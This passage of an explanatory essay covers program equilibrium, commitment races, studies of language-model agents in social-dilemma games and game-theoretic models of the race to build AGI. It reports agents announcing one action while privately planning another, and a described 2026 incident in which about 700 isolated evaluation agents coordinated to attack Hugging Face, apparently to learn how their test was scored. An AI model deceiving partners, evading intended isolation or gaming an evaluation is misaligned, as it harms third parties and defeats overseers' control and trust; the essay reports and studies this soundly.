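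But exact matching is brittle. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two players who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would also get 1 each. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider adding a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it.

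A more natural approach is to run the other program and see what it does. But if Ann's program runs Ben's and Ben's runs Ann's, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running the opponent's program, and otherwise runs it and copies its move. If it cooperates without running the other program 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations stops after about twenty steps on average. Two such programs always cooperate with each other. A program that always defects gets an average of only 1.1 against one of them, so Ben has no reason to submit it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this approach treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if their code differs.

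### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use logic instead of simulation. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the logic never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is not obvious, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first, so it looks as if both searches must fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, all of them got it wrong at first. The argument that they cooperate has four steps.

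1. Suppose that there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot would find it, learn that its opponent cooperates, and cooperate.
2. The logical system can carry out step 1 for itself. It can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate.
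4. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so they can be written in different languages or even use different systems of logic. It assumes that they can search through proofs of any length, but Critch removed this assumption by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two programs of this kind will cooperate if each searches far enough, even if their limits differ.

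FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it a payoff of 2 when defecting would have given it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This table shows how the programs treat three kinds of opponent.

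| Program | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against a reworded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation (5 per cent version) | Cooperates | Defects 95 per cent of the time | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everybody except that one. Barasz and colleagues claim only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

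### How far conditional commitments can go

Programs are only one way to make commitments depend on each other. Such commitments can be circular. If Ann commits to doing whatever Ben does, and Ben commits to doing whatever Ann does, the commitments don't determine what either will do. If Ben instead commits to doing the opposite of what Ann does, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, designed a set of simple, voluntary commitment devices that avoid these circles. They proved that with these devices, the players in any two-person game can reach every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each at least what they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs include the payoffs from mutual cooperation, but also those from the lopsided arrangement in which Ann averages 2.33 and Ben 1.33.

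The theorem assumes that each player can see the other's commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this requires agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that commitments in different forms may not work together.

### What commitment leaves unsettled

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game, although repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. But in the dilemmas they study, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If Ann always defects and rejects every contract, Ben can do no better than defect too. The mediator comes closest to removing this problem, because delegating to it is never worse than defecting. With the other arrangements, the players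 still need a reason to expect each other to take part.

Agents may also disagree about which of the better outcomes to choose. Suppose Ann's program will cooperate only with one that lets her defect every third round, while Ben's requires both to cooperate in every round. Each program can read the other perfectly, but both defect. Barasz and colleagues leave this problem open, and add that it is easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize they will lose unless a majority forms.

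Private information can prevent agreement even when both sides would gain from it. Suppose Ben is selling something he has no use for. It is worth either 4 or 10 to Ann, with equal probability, and only she knows which. If Ben binds himself to a price of 4, he always sells and gets 4, but if he binds himself to 10, he sells half the time and gets 5 on average. He therefore chooses 10, and half the time a sale that could have benefited both doesn't happen. Ann has no reason to prove what the thing is worth to her, because Ben would then charge her that amount.

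More generally, *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting what they know. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton also let players make disclosure conditional. Ann's program could reveal her true value only if Ben's program is bound to charge 3 when the value is 4 and 8 when it is 10. The sale then always happens. Ben expects 5.5 instead of 5, and Ann gains 1 or 2 instead of nothing. This works only if her program can't misreport the value.

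The power to commit can also set off a race to commit first. In the earlier example of dividing 10 units, whoever first binds themselves to demanding 8 leaves the other with a choice between 2 and nothing. Suppose the players would split the 10 units equally if neither rushed to commit, and would both get nothing if both bound themselves to 8 at once. If they are alike and can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each rushes with probability 60 per cent. They then clash 36 per cent of the time, and each expects only 3.2 units, instead of the 5 they would get if neither rushed.

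Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. He worried that agents would bind themselves early, before thinking carefully about what they were committing to. Being able to read each other's programs doesn't necessarily help. If Ben's program gives way to any commitment it finds in Ann's, Ann gains by making one, so Ben may prefer a program that doesn't read Ann's. If neither program reads the other, they can clash as before.

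### Making a clash less costly

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy they called a safe Pareto improvement. The players change their programs' instructions without trying to agree on who should win, and the change leaves each player at least as well off, however the programs would otherwise have played.

For instance, Ann and Ben could tell their programs to bargain as before, except that whenever the programs would have clashed and got nothing, each player gets 3. If the programs still clash 36 per cent of the time, each player's expected payoff rises from 3.2 to about 4.3, and neither player has to predict who would give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the same kind of guarantee from programs that renegotiate. Whenever their original choices would have led to a wasteful outcome, the programs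 switch to one that is better for both players.

The improvement depends on the programs bargaining as though a clash still left them with nothing. If they take the milder outcome of a clash into account, demanding 8 yields 3 if the other program also demands 8 and 8 if it doesn't, while not demanding 8 yields 2 or 5 in the same two cases. Both programs then always demand 8, and each player gets 3, which is less than they had to begin with.

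Tobias Baumann had suggested something similar for threats in 2017, which he called surrogate goals. An AI agent might be designed to care as much about some harmless event, such as the deletion of a worthless file, as about a real loss to its owner. An extortionist could then threaten to delete the file and have as much leverage as before. If the agent refused and the extortionist carried out the threat, nobody would suffer real damage. But this works only if the extortionist believes that the agent really cares about the file.

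These schemes reduce the damage from a failed bargain but don't settle the bargain. The stronger party keeps its advantage, and the parties may disagree over which improvement to adopt. In the example, Ann might want the clashes to end with 4 for her and 2 for Ben.

### What people lack and AI systems might have

People can meet repeatedly, hire mediators and sign contracts, but they can't give each other a readable copy of their decision-making process. Critch calls access to each other's source code an extreme scenario for two people but a trivial one for computer systems. Barasz and colleagues think that governments and companies may resemble the programs in the paper more than individuals do, but doubt that the results carry over in any straightforward way. A government can publish its laws and procedures, for example, but officials still decide how to apply them.

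Critch's description fits present-day AI systems less well than older software. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts and nobody writes by hand. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that feeding one neural network's weights into another would take enormous computation, and that the weights don't describe behaviour in a usable form. They propose that agents write their strategies as short programs, which language models then read and respond to. Even for ordinary code, no general method can determine what every possible program will do, so the models can only approximate how these programs will behave.

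A short program binds an AI agent only if the program actually controls what happens. Schlegel and Sun warn that an agent's owner could change the code after inspection or keep hidden copies. Secure hardware can show outsiders which model is running, but not what the model will do.

Two copies of one AI model could confirm that their weights are the same, which people can never do, and this might be almost enough for exact matching. They would also have to compare their instructions and everything else they had been given to read, since a copy working for Ann and a copy working for Ben may act differently. Models from different companies couldn't use this method.

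A language model, like a person, can promise to cooperate if its partner does, and give its reasons, without being able to show that it will keep the promise. Unless the partner can check that the promise governs the model's choice, the payoffs are the same as if the model had said nothing. Even if the model is bound by its promise, its owner might not be, and could use a second system to do what the first had promised not to do.

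## How do today's AI agents behave in the same dilemmas?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as sending messages, making trades or running code. Researchers have tested these agents in versions of Hardin's pasture, the pot game and the prisoner's dilemma, usually by describing the rules in words and asking each agent for its choice.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of such a dilemma. Five copies of one model share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and decide each month how much to take. Only the largest models ever sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success, as it was for people in the experiments by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner.

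The agents may have overfished because they didn't foresee the results. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the main experiments, including one that told agents the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Large models could manage the resource with or without this reminder, but smaller ones failed without it.

More reasoning doesn't always help models cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that some ordinary models free-rode less in a public goods game than models trained to reason at length before answering.

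### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ways to get AI agents to cooperate. They tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small model Qwen3-30B. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released more capable models, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

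The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points. They gave the actions neutral labels so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the choice. They tested every combination of models three times in most experiments, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

The first two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma, with Ann and Ben's payoffs, and a three-player pot game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both could earn 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, so in theory both end up at 2. In the fourth, the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.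 They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.

The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved under each arrangement. Universal defection counts as 0 per cent and universal cooperation as 100 per cent.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Pot game | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
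| Reputation, simple records | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, full records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without any arrangement, five of the six configurations defected almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, except in the pot game, where it free rode in about 80 per cent of cases. Game theory predicts this defection from players who care only about their own points. The wide gaps between the arrangements are more surprising, because in theory each can sustain full cooperation.

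Repetition worked much better in the two-player prisoner's dilemma than in the three-player pot game. This may be partly because a player in the pot game who stops contributing in order to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributor.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the winner became available to everyone, so a group often needed only one good proposal. In the pot game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote.

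The agents also gained unequally under contracts. On average across the four games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, because other players paid it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

They also ran a stag hunt, where the players need trust rather than new payoffs. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium. Every arrangement solved this problem, except that contracts failed for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Contracts may have been too complicated for the weaker models.

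### Why reputation did so little

In the reputation setting, the models changed partners every round and could see what each new partner had done before. In one version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models cooperated less when they had this fuller record, although in theory it should help players recognise a justified defection.

The models punished defection but didn't reward cooperation. When a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58 per cent of cases and never gave reciprocity as a reason.

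The models cooperated more when records were shorter, which suggests that they handled long histories badly. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models therefore weren't simply following the strategies that make reputation work in theory.

### When better-earning models replace the others

People who use AI agents will probably switch to those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and letting the better earners become more common over 1,000 steps. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because changing partners made it impossible to assign a payoff to each pairing of models.

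| Arrangement | Share of the gain at the start | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection worked against GPT-4o both with and without contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma without any arrangement, it sometimes cooperated with defectors, so it would end up earning 0.47 per game while a constant defector earned 1. With contracts, it sometimes defected when cooperating would have earned more, so it would earn 1.51 while reliable cooperators earned 2. Selection favours the behaviour that earns the most, so a group that wants cooperation has to change the payoffs first.

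The simulation included only six existing models, so it doesn't show whether someone could build a new model that exploits the cooperators. Cooperation may also harm outsiders. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, full cooperation means that two sellers keep their prices high, which their customers would consider collusion.

Selection can also work against cooperation when the population is small. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a ten-round game in which six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the group's contributions reach 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, the players keep whatever they have left. If the total falls short, they lose everything with a probability set in advance.

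Within any one group, members who contribute less end up with more than the others. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often contributed for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last. With a 90 per cent risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random.

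When the risk was moderate or high, selection in a population of thirty with randomly formed groups instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed its exact share. This change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. Tewolde and colleagues' method effectively assumes a very large population, so their encouraging result might not hold where a few agents compare themselves only with each other.

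Mixing models also exposed a weakness in groups that contribute exactly enough. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

### What an agent's promise is worth

Agents at work will often announce what they intend to do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they then do it. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

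In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal. Each gets a payoff of 2 if all order it, but 3 if all order the cheap one. Five copies of GPT-5.2 all ordered the expensive meal, and 97 per cent of the time they had announced that they would do otherwise. In more than 90 per cent of these cases, the agent had already described the deviation in its private plan.

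Some agents cooperated despite breaking their announcements, while others were honest about not cooperating. In the same game, copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements 98 per cent of the time, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, so each earned almost 3. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive meal. They reported much more trust in each other, but still earned only 2.

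Honesty varied more between games than between models. Claude Opus 4.6 never went back on an announcement in one game but went back on 62 per cent of its announcements in another.

In mixed groups, the agent that took announcements seriously fared worst. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round in the restaurant game, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, while the Claude agents treated them as nonbinding. The gap grew slightly when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

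Newer models' words can also fail to match their actions. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each apologise and then asked for its next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, yet went on defecting even when its partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both players had cooperated.

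In a second experiment, an agent could take on part of its partner's penalty when it apologised. After only one player had defected, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro preceded mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral didn't. Compensation increases the apologising agent's own penalty, but both players can still defect in the next round.

### Contracts that the agents write

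If an agent's word isn't reliable, a binding contract may work better. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of copies of the same model. The players crossed a small board of red and blue squares and had to give up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One held mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help.

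Players could promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, they failed to honour 32 per cent of them, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Some failures may not have been deliberate, because a player could run out of the right chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a computer recorded the agreed transfers and carried them out automatically. In another, the contract was an ordinary conversation, and a separate language model judged whether it covered each move. The table shows how often both players reached the goal on boards where each needed the other.

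| Contract | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language, with a judge | 46% |
| Automatic transfers | 79% |

The ordinary-language contracts provided for about as many transfers as the automatic ones. Both kinds usually left part of the route uncovered, so the players still had to trade. Players with ordinary-language contracts traded only half as often, and usually explained that the contract made further trades unnecessary. So an incomplete contract can be worse than no contract if the parties believe it is complete.

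On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Outside the laboratory, a stronger player with no reason to sign such a contract might refuse it. Wyse and colleagues ran most of the models only once on each board and never paired different models.

### Does the prompt make the models selfish?

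Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, so a model that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma is only following instructions. They did this deliberately, because a social dilemma exists only if the payoffs include everything a player cares about. Their experiment therefore can't show how the same models would behave without a stated goal.

Huynh and colleagues did vary the goal. In their usual prompt, they told the agent that the group "must" reach the target but not what the agent itself should want. They removed the moral language in a second prompt, and in a third they also told the agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows how much each model contributed, out of 40 units, when there was no risk of disaster and contributing helped nobody.

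| Model | Usual prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

One sentence setting a selfish goal nearly eliminated contributions from two models and greatly reduced those of a third. Instructions can therefore account for much of the apparent selfishness in such experiments, but they don't fully explain how the models behave. Grok barely responded to the selfish goal, and GPT-4o often cooperated in the other study despite having a similar goal. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording and didn't test a prompt that told agents to care about the group.

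The contributions under the usual prompt weren't good evidence of concern for others either, since they benefited nobody. Four of the five models also contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. With a 10 per cent risk, a player in a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep 36 units, while contributing an equal share of the target leaves only 20. With a 90 per cent risk, a player in a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep only 4. When asked which choice would leave them with more units, three of the models usually answered correctly, yet they contributed almost the same amount at both levels of risk. They may have been contributing an equal share out of habit.

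Selfish instructions are plausible. Wyse and colleagues point out that someone who gives an agent access to a bank account doesn't want it to give the money away, even for a good cause. If companies and customers tell their agents to put them first, the results from agents given a selfish goal may be the more relevant ones.

### Comparing agents with people

None of these studies tested people and AI agents side by side under the same instructions. The closest is the study by Huynh and colleagues, which used the same rules as an earlier experiment with people. In that experiment, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. People evidently responded to the risk, while most of the models hardly did.

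But the people played for money, while an agent's points matter to it only because the prompt says they do, if they matter at all. Tewolde and colleagues also note that people in one experiment gave more under indirect reciprocity, where help comes from someone other than the person they helped, than under direct reciprocity. The models did the reverse. The experiment with people used a different game, so the contrast is only suggestive.

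The same caution applies to the public goods experiments. Students typically began by contributing about half of what they had, whereas most models in the three-player pot game contributed almost nothing. But the students, unlike the models, had not been told to maximise their own earnings. A fairer test would give both groups the same written goal and the same partners, and also test both without a stated goal.

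### From games to real work

An agent at work rarely receives a list of actions and payoffs. It may have to discover what it can do, and it may not realise that its choices affect anyone else. Neutral labels also don't fully hide that a game is a test. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash identifies the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and works out the textbook answer. Shi and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

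The laboratory results are useful as warnings about what can go wrong, but they can't be used to predict how often it will. They show that a model can cooperate with its own copies but not with others, or answer correctly but act differently. A developer could check for both problems before putting agents to work together.

In July 2026, AI agents worked together in a way that no game had offered as a choice. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

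The incident is evidence that hundreds of instances of similar models can coordinate without a ruler or a contract, and without anyone asking them to, whereas Hume thought that a thousand neighbours could never agree to drain a meadow. The instances could also exchange messages far faster than neighbours can.

This is weaker evidence that the agents can solve a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by leaving the work to others, and the counts don't show whether that was true here. If the agents wanted the same result and lost nothing by helping, they only needed to coordinate. METR thought the attack's main aim was probably to learn how the test was scored. That information might have helped even agents that took no part, so some of the other 500 may have been free riding. Others may have refused or never had a chance to join.

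We also can't tell from the incident whether the agents cooperated because they were similar, since there was no comparable group of different models. In the experiments, copies of the same model often failed to cooperate. Five copies of GPT-5.2 all ordered the expensive meal, and pairs of Qwen3-30B broke nearly all their promises. Whether many copies can count as one agent is a separate question, which we can't settle by counting how many joined an attack.

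## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

The companies and governments that build AI may face a social dilemma. Each might like everyone to slow down, but expect to be overtaken if it slows down alone. They are usually racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Many commentators call this race a prisoner's dilemma, often to argue that no pause could last. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so researchers have built models to find which payoffs would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

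### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with a probability x of less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for misuse, war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

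Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 per cent. The table shows a country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| What the countries do | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Only the other country accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, accelerating alone is no longer worthwhile, and the game is a stag hunt. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The model therefore allows for either game, despite the report's title.

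Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country has accelerated, both bear c anyway, and the other gains 2 by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that a second reckless country adds no risk.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With the figures for a cost of 1, no profits along the way and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country that keeps to an agreed baseline expects a payoff of 6. If it accelerates and the other responds by accelerating permanently, it expects only 5.2, because AGI probably won't arrive before the other responds. The threat of permanent acceleration works as long as the chance of arrival is below one half per round and each country can see what the other is doing.

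### What would the commons be?

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, treat compliance with ethical guidelines for AI as a social dilemma. Everyone benefits if developers generally comply, but a developer that ignores a guideline avoids the burden of following it. In their model, compliance spreads or dies out in a population partly by chance. They conclude that cooperation is most likely to succeed in small groups where the burden of complying is light and people think the risk of failure is high.

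Following ethical guidelines is more like contributing to the shared pot in a public goods game than grazing Hardin's pasture, which the title recalls, because no developer uses up a guideline. The closest equivalent to the pasture's grass is probably public trust, which one company's accident could destroy for all of them, or the amount of risk the world can safely bear.

Users of a real pasture also get a warning when they overuse it. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that overfishing eventually makes restraint attractive, because the catch shrinks and everyone can see it. AI capability doesn't run out with use, a rival's lead may be invisible, and the race may have only one decisive round. The post therefore describes AGI as a permanent prisoner's dilemma. But it concedes that the temptation to race depends on whether the winner can control what it builds.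 If racers expect to lose control, the game becomes more like a stag hunt.

### When building alone stops paying

An August 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates how likely loss of control has to be for this to happen. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. Winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, and if neither builds, both get 0. Whoever wins has a probability q of losing control of its AI, which costs each side D. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out. One side's expected payoffs are then:

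- building alone: (1 − q)W − qD
- both building: −qD
- only the other side building: −(1 − q)W − qD

If the other side builds, building is better by (1 − q)W, so a race is an equilibrium unless loss of control is certain. If the other side doesn't build, building yields more than 0 only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q < W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below that threshold and a stag hunt when q is above it.

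Suppose that W is 10 and D is 90. The crossover is 10/100, or 10 per cent.

| What the two sides do | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

The post was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". With these payoffs, the crossover is 50 per cent only if losing control is no worse than losing the race. If losing control is nine times as bad, the crossover falls to 10 per cent.

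Just above the crossover, though, a pause requires almost complete trust. A side does better to hold back only if it thinks the other will hold back with a probability greater than (1 − q)W/(qD), which is close to 1 at that point.

| Chance of losing control | Payoff from building alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | −1 | 90% |
| 15% | −5 | 63% |
| 20% | −10 | 44% |
| 40% | −30 | 17% |

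The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. Someone who had these payoffs and put the probability at exactly 10 per cent would be at the crossover, where building and holding back are equally good even with complete trust.

The post also notes that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a side that builds alone can't lose it. But the worse losing is, the more a side must trust the other before holding back. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, a side that put q at 20 per cent would have to be 71 per cent sure that the other would hold back, up from 44 per cent.

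### Leaders who disagree, or who bear only part of the loss

The calculation assumes that both governments believe the same q. Suppose instead that one puts q at 20 per cent and the other puts it at 5 per cent. The less worried government gains 5 by building alone, so it will build whatever the other does. The more worried government can predict this, and by its own estimate it gets −18 by building too and −26 by holding back, so it also builds. One optimistic government is therefore enough to produce the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build although both would prefer that neither did.

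The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic enough to estimate q below the crossover. If each of ten developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. A pause among ten also requires each developer to trust the other nine.

The leaders who decide whether to build may collect the gains while other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose a company's leaders receive the full 10 from winning but bear only 10 of the loss of 90. Their crossover is 50 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, their expected payoff from building alone is 6, but it would be −10 if they bore the whole loss. They are in a prisoner's dilemma with their rivals, and outsiders bear most of the risk. This example fits a disaster that ruins other people better than one that kills everybody, including the leaders.

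A leader may also gain more personally from winning than it seems. A commenter on the August post suggested that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. If that raised W to 90, the crossover would be 50 per cent even for someone who bore the full loss.

Sharing the prize lowers the crossover instead. If the winner had to share its gains, so that winning meant a gain of only 5 and losing meant a loss of only 5, the crossover would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. But if the gain from winning is much larger than the loss from losing, and loss of control seems very unlikely, both sides may prefer a race to a pause. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Neither side then gains from a treaty to stop building, though outsiders may still want one.

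### Does holding back alone reduce the danger?

In the models above, a side that holds back while its rival races still faces the same catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a continuous-time model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It finds that the size of the shared catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision to delay or deploy. A larger catastrophe only widens the "suicide region", where players deploy even though the expected value of deploying is negative.

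Under the August post's payoffs, if a side expects its rival to build, it loses qD whether or not it builds too, so making D larger doesn't change its choice. The size of D matters only if the side thinks its rival might hold back.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that a state that pauses to work on safety can still win, and that no catastrophe follows if it does. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. A state therefore reduces the danger by pausing even if its rival races, and it will do so if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

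Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states. The costs of catastrophe are multiples of the value of winning safely.

| Advantage of winning | Uncertainty about the winner | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes 70 per cent | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

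The states race below the lower threshold, and both pause above the higher one without needing an agreement. Between the two, they are in a game of trust, and each should pause only if it expects the other to.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause doesn't help, because the leader's pause gives the laggard its opportunity.

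Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government now puts the cost above the thresholds. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

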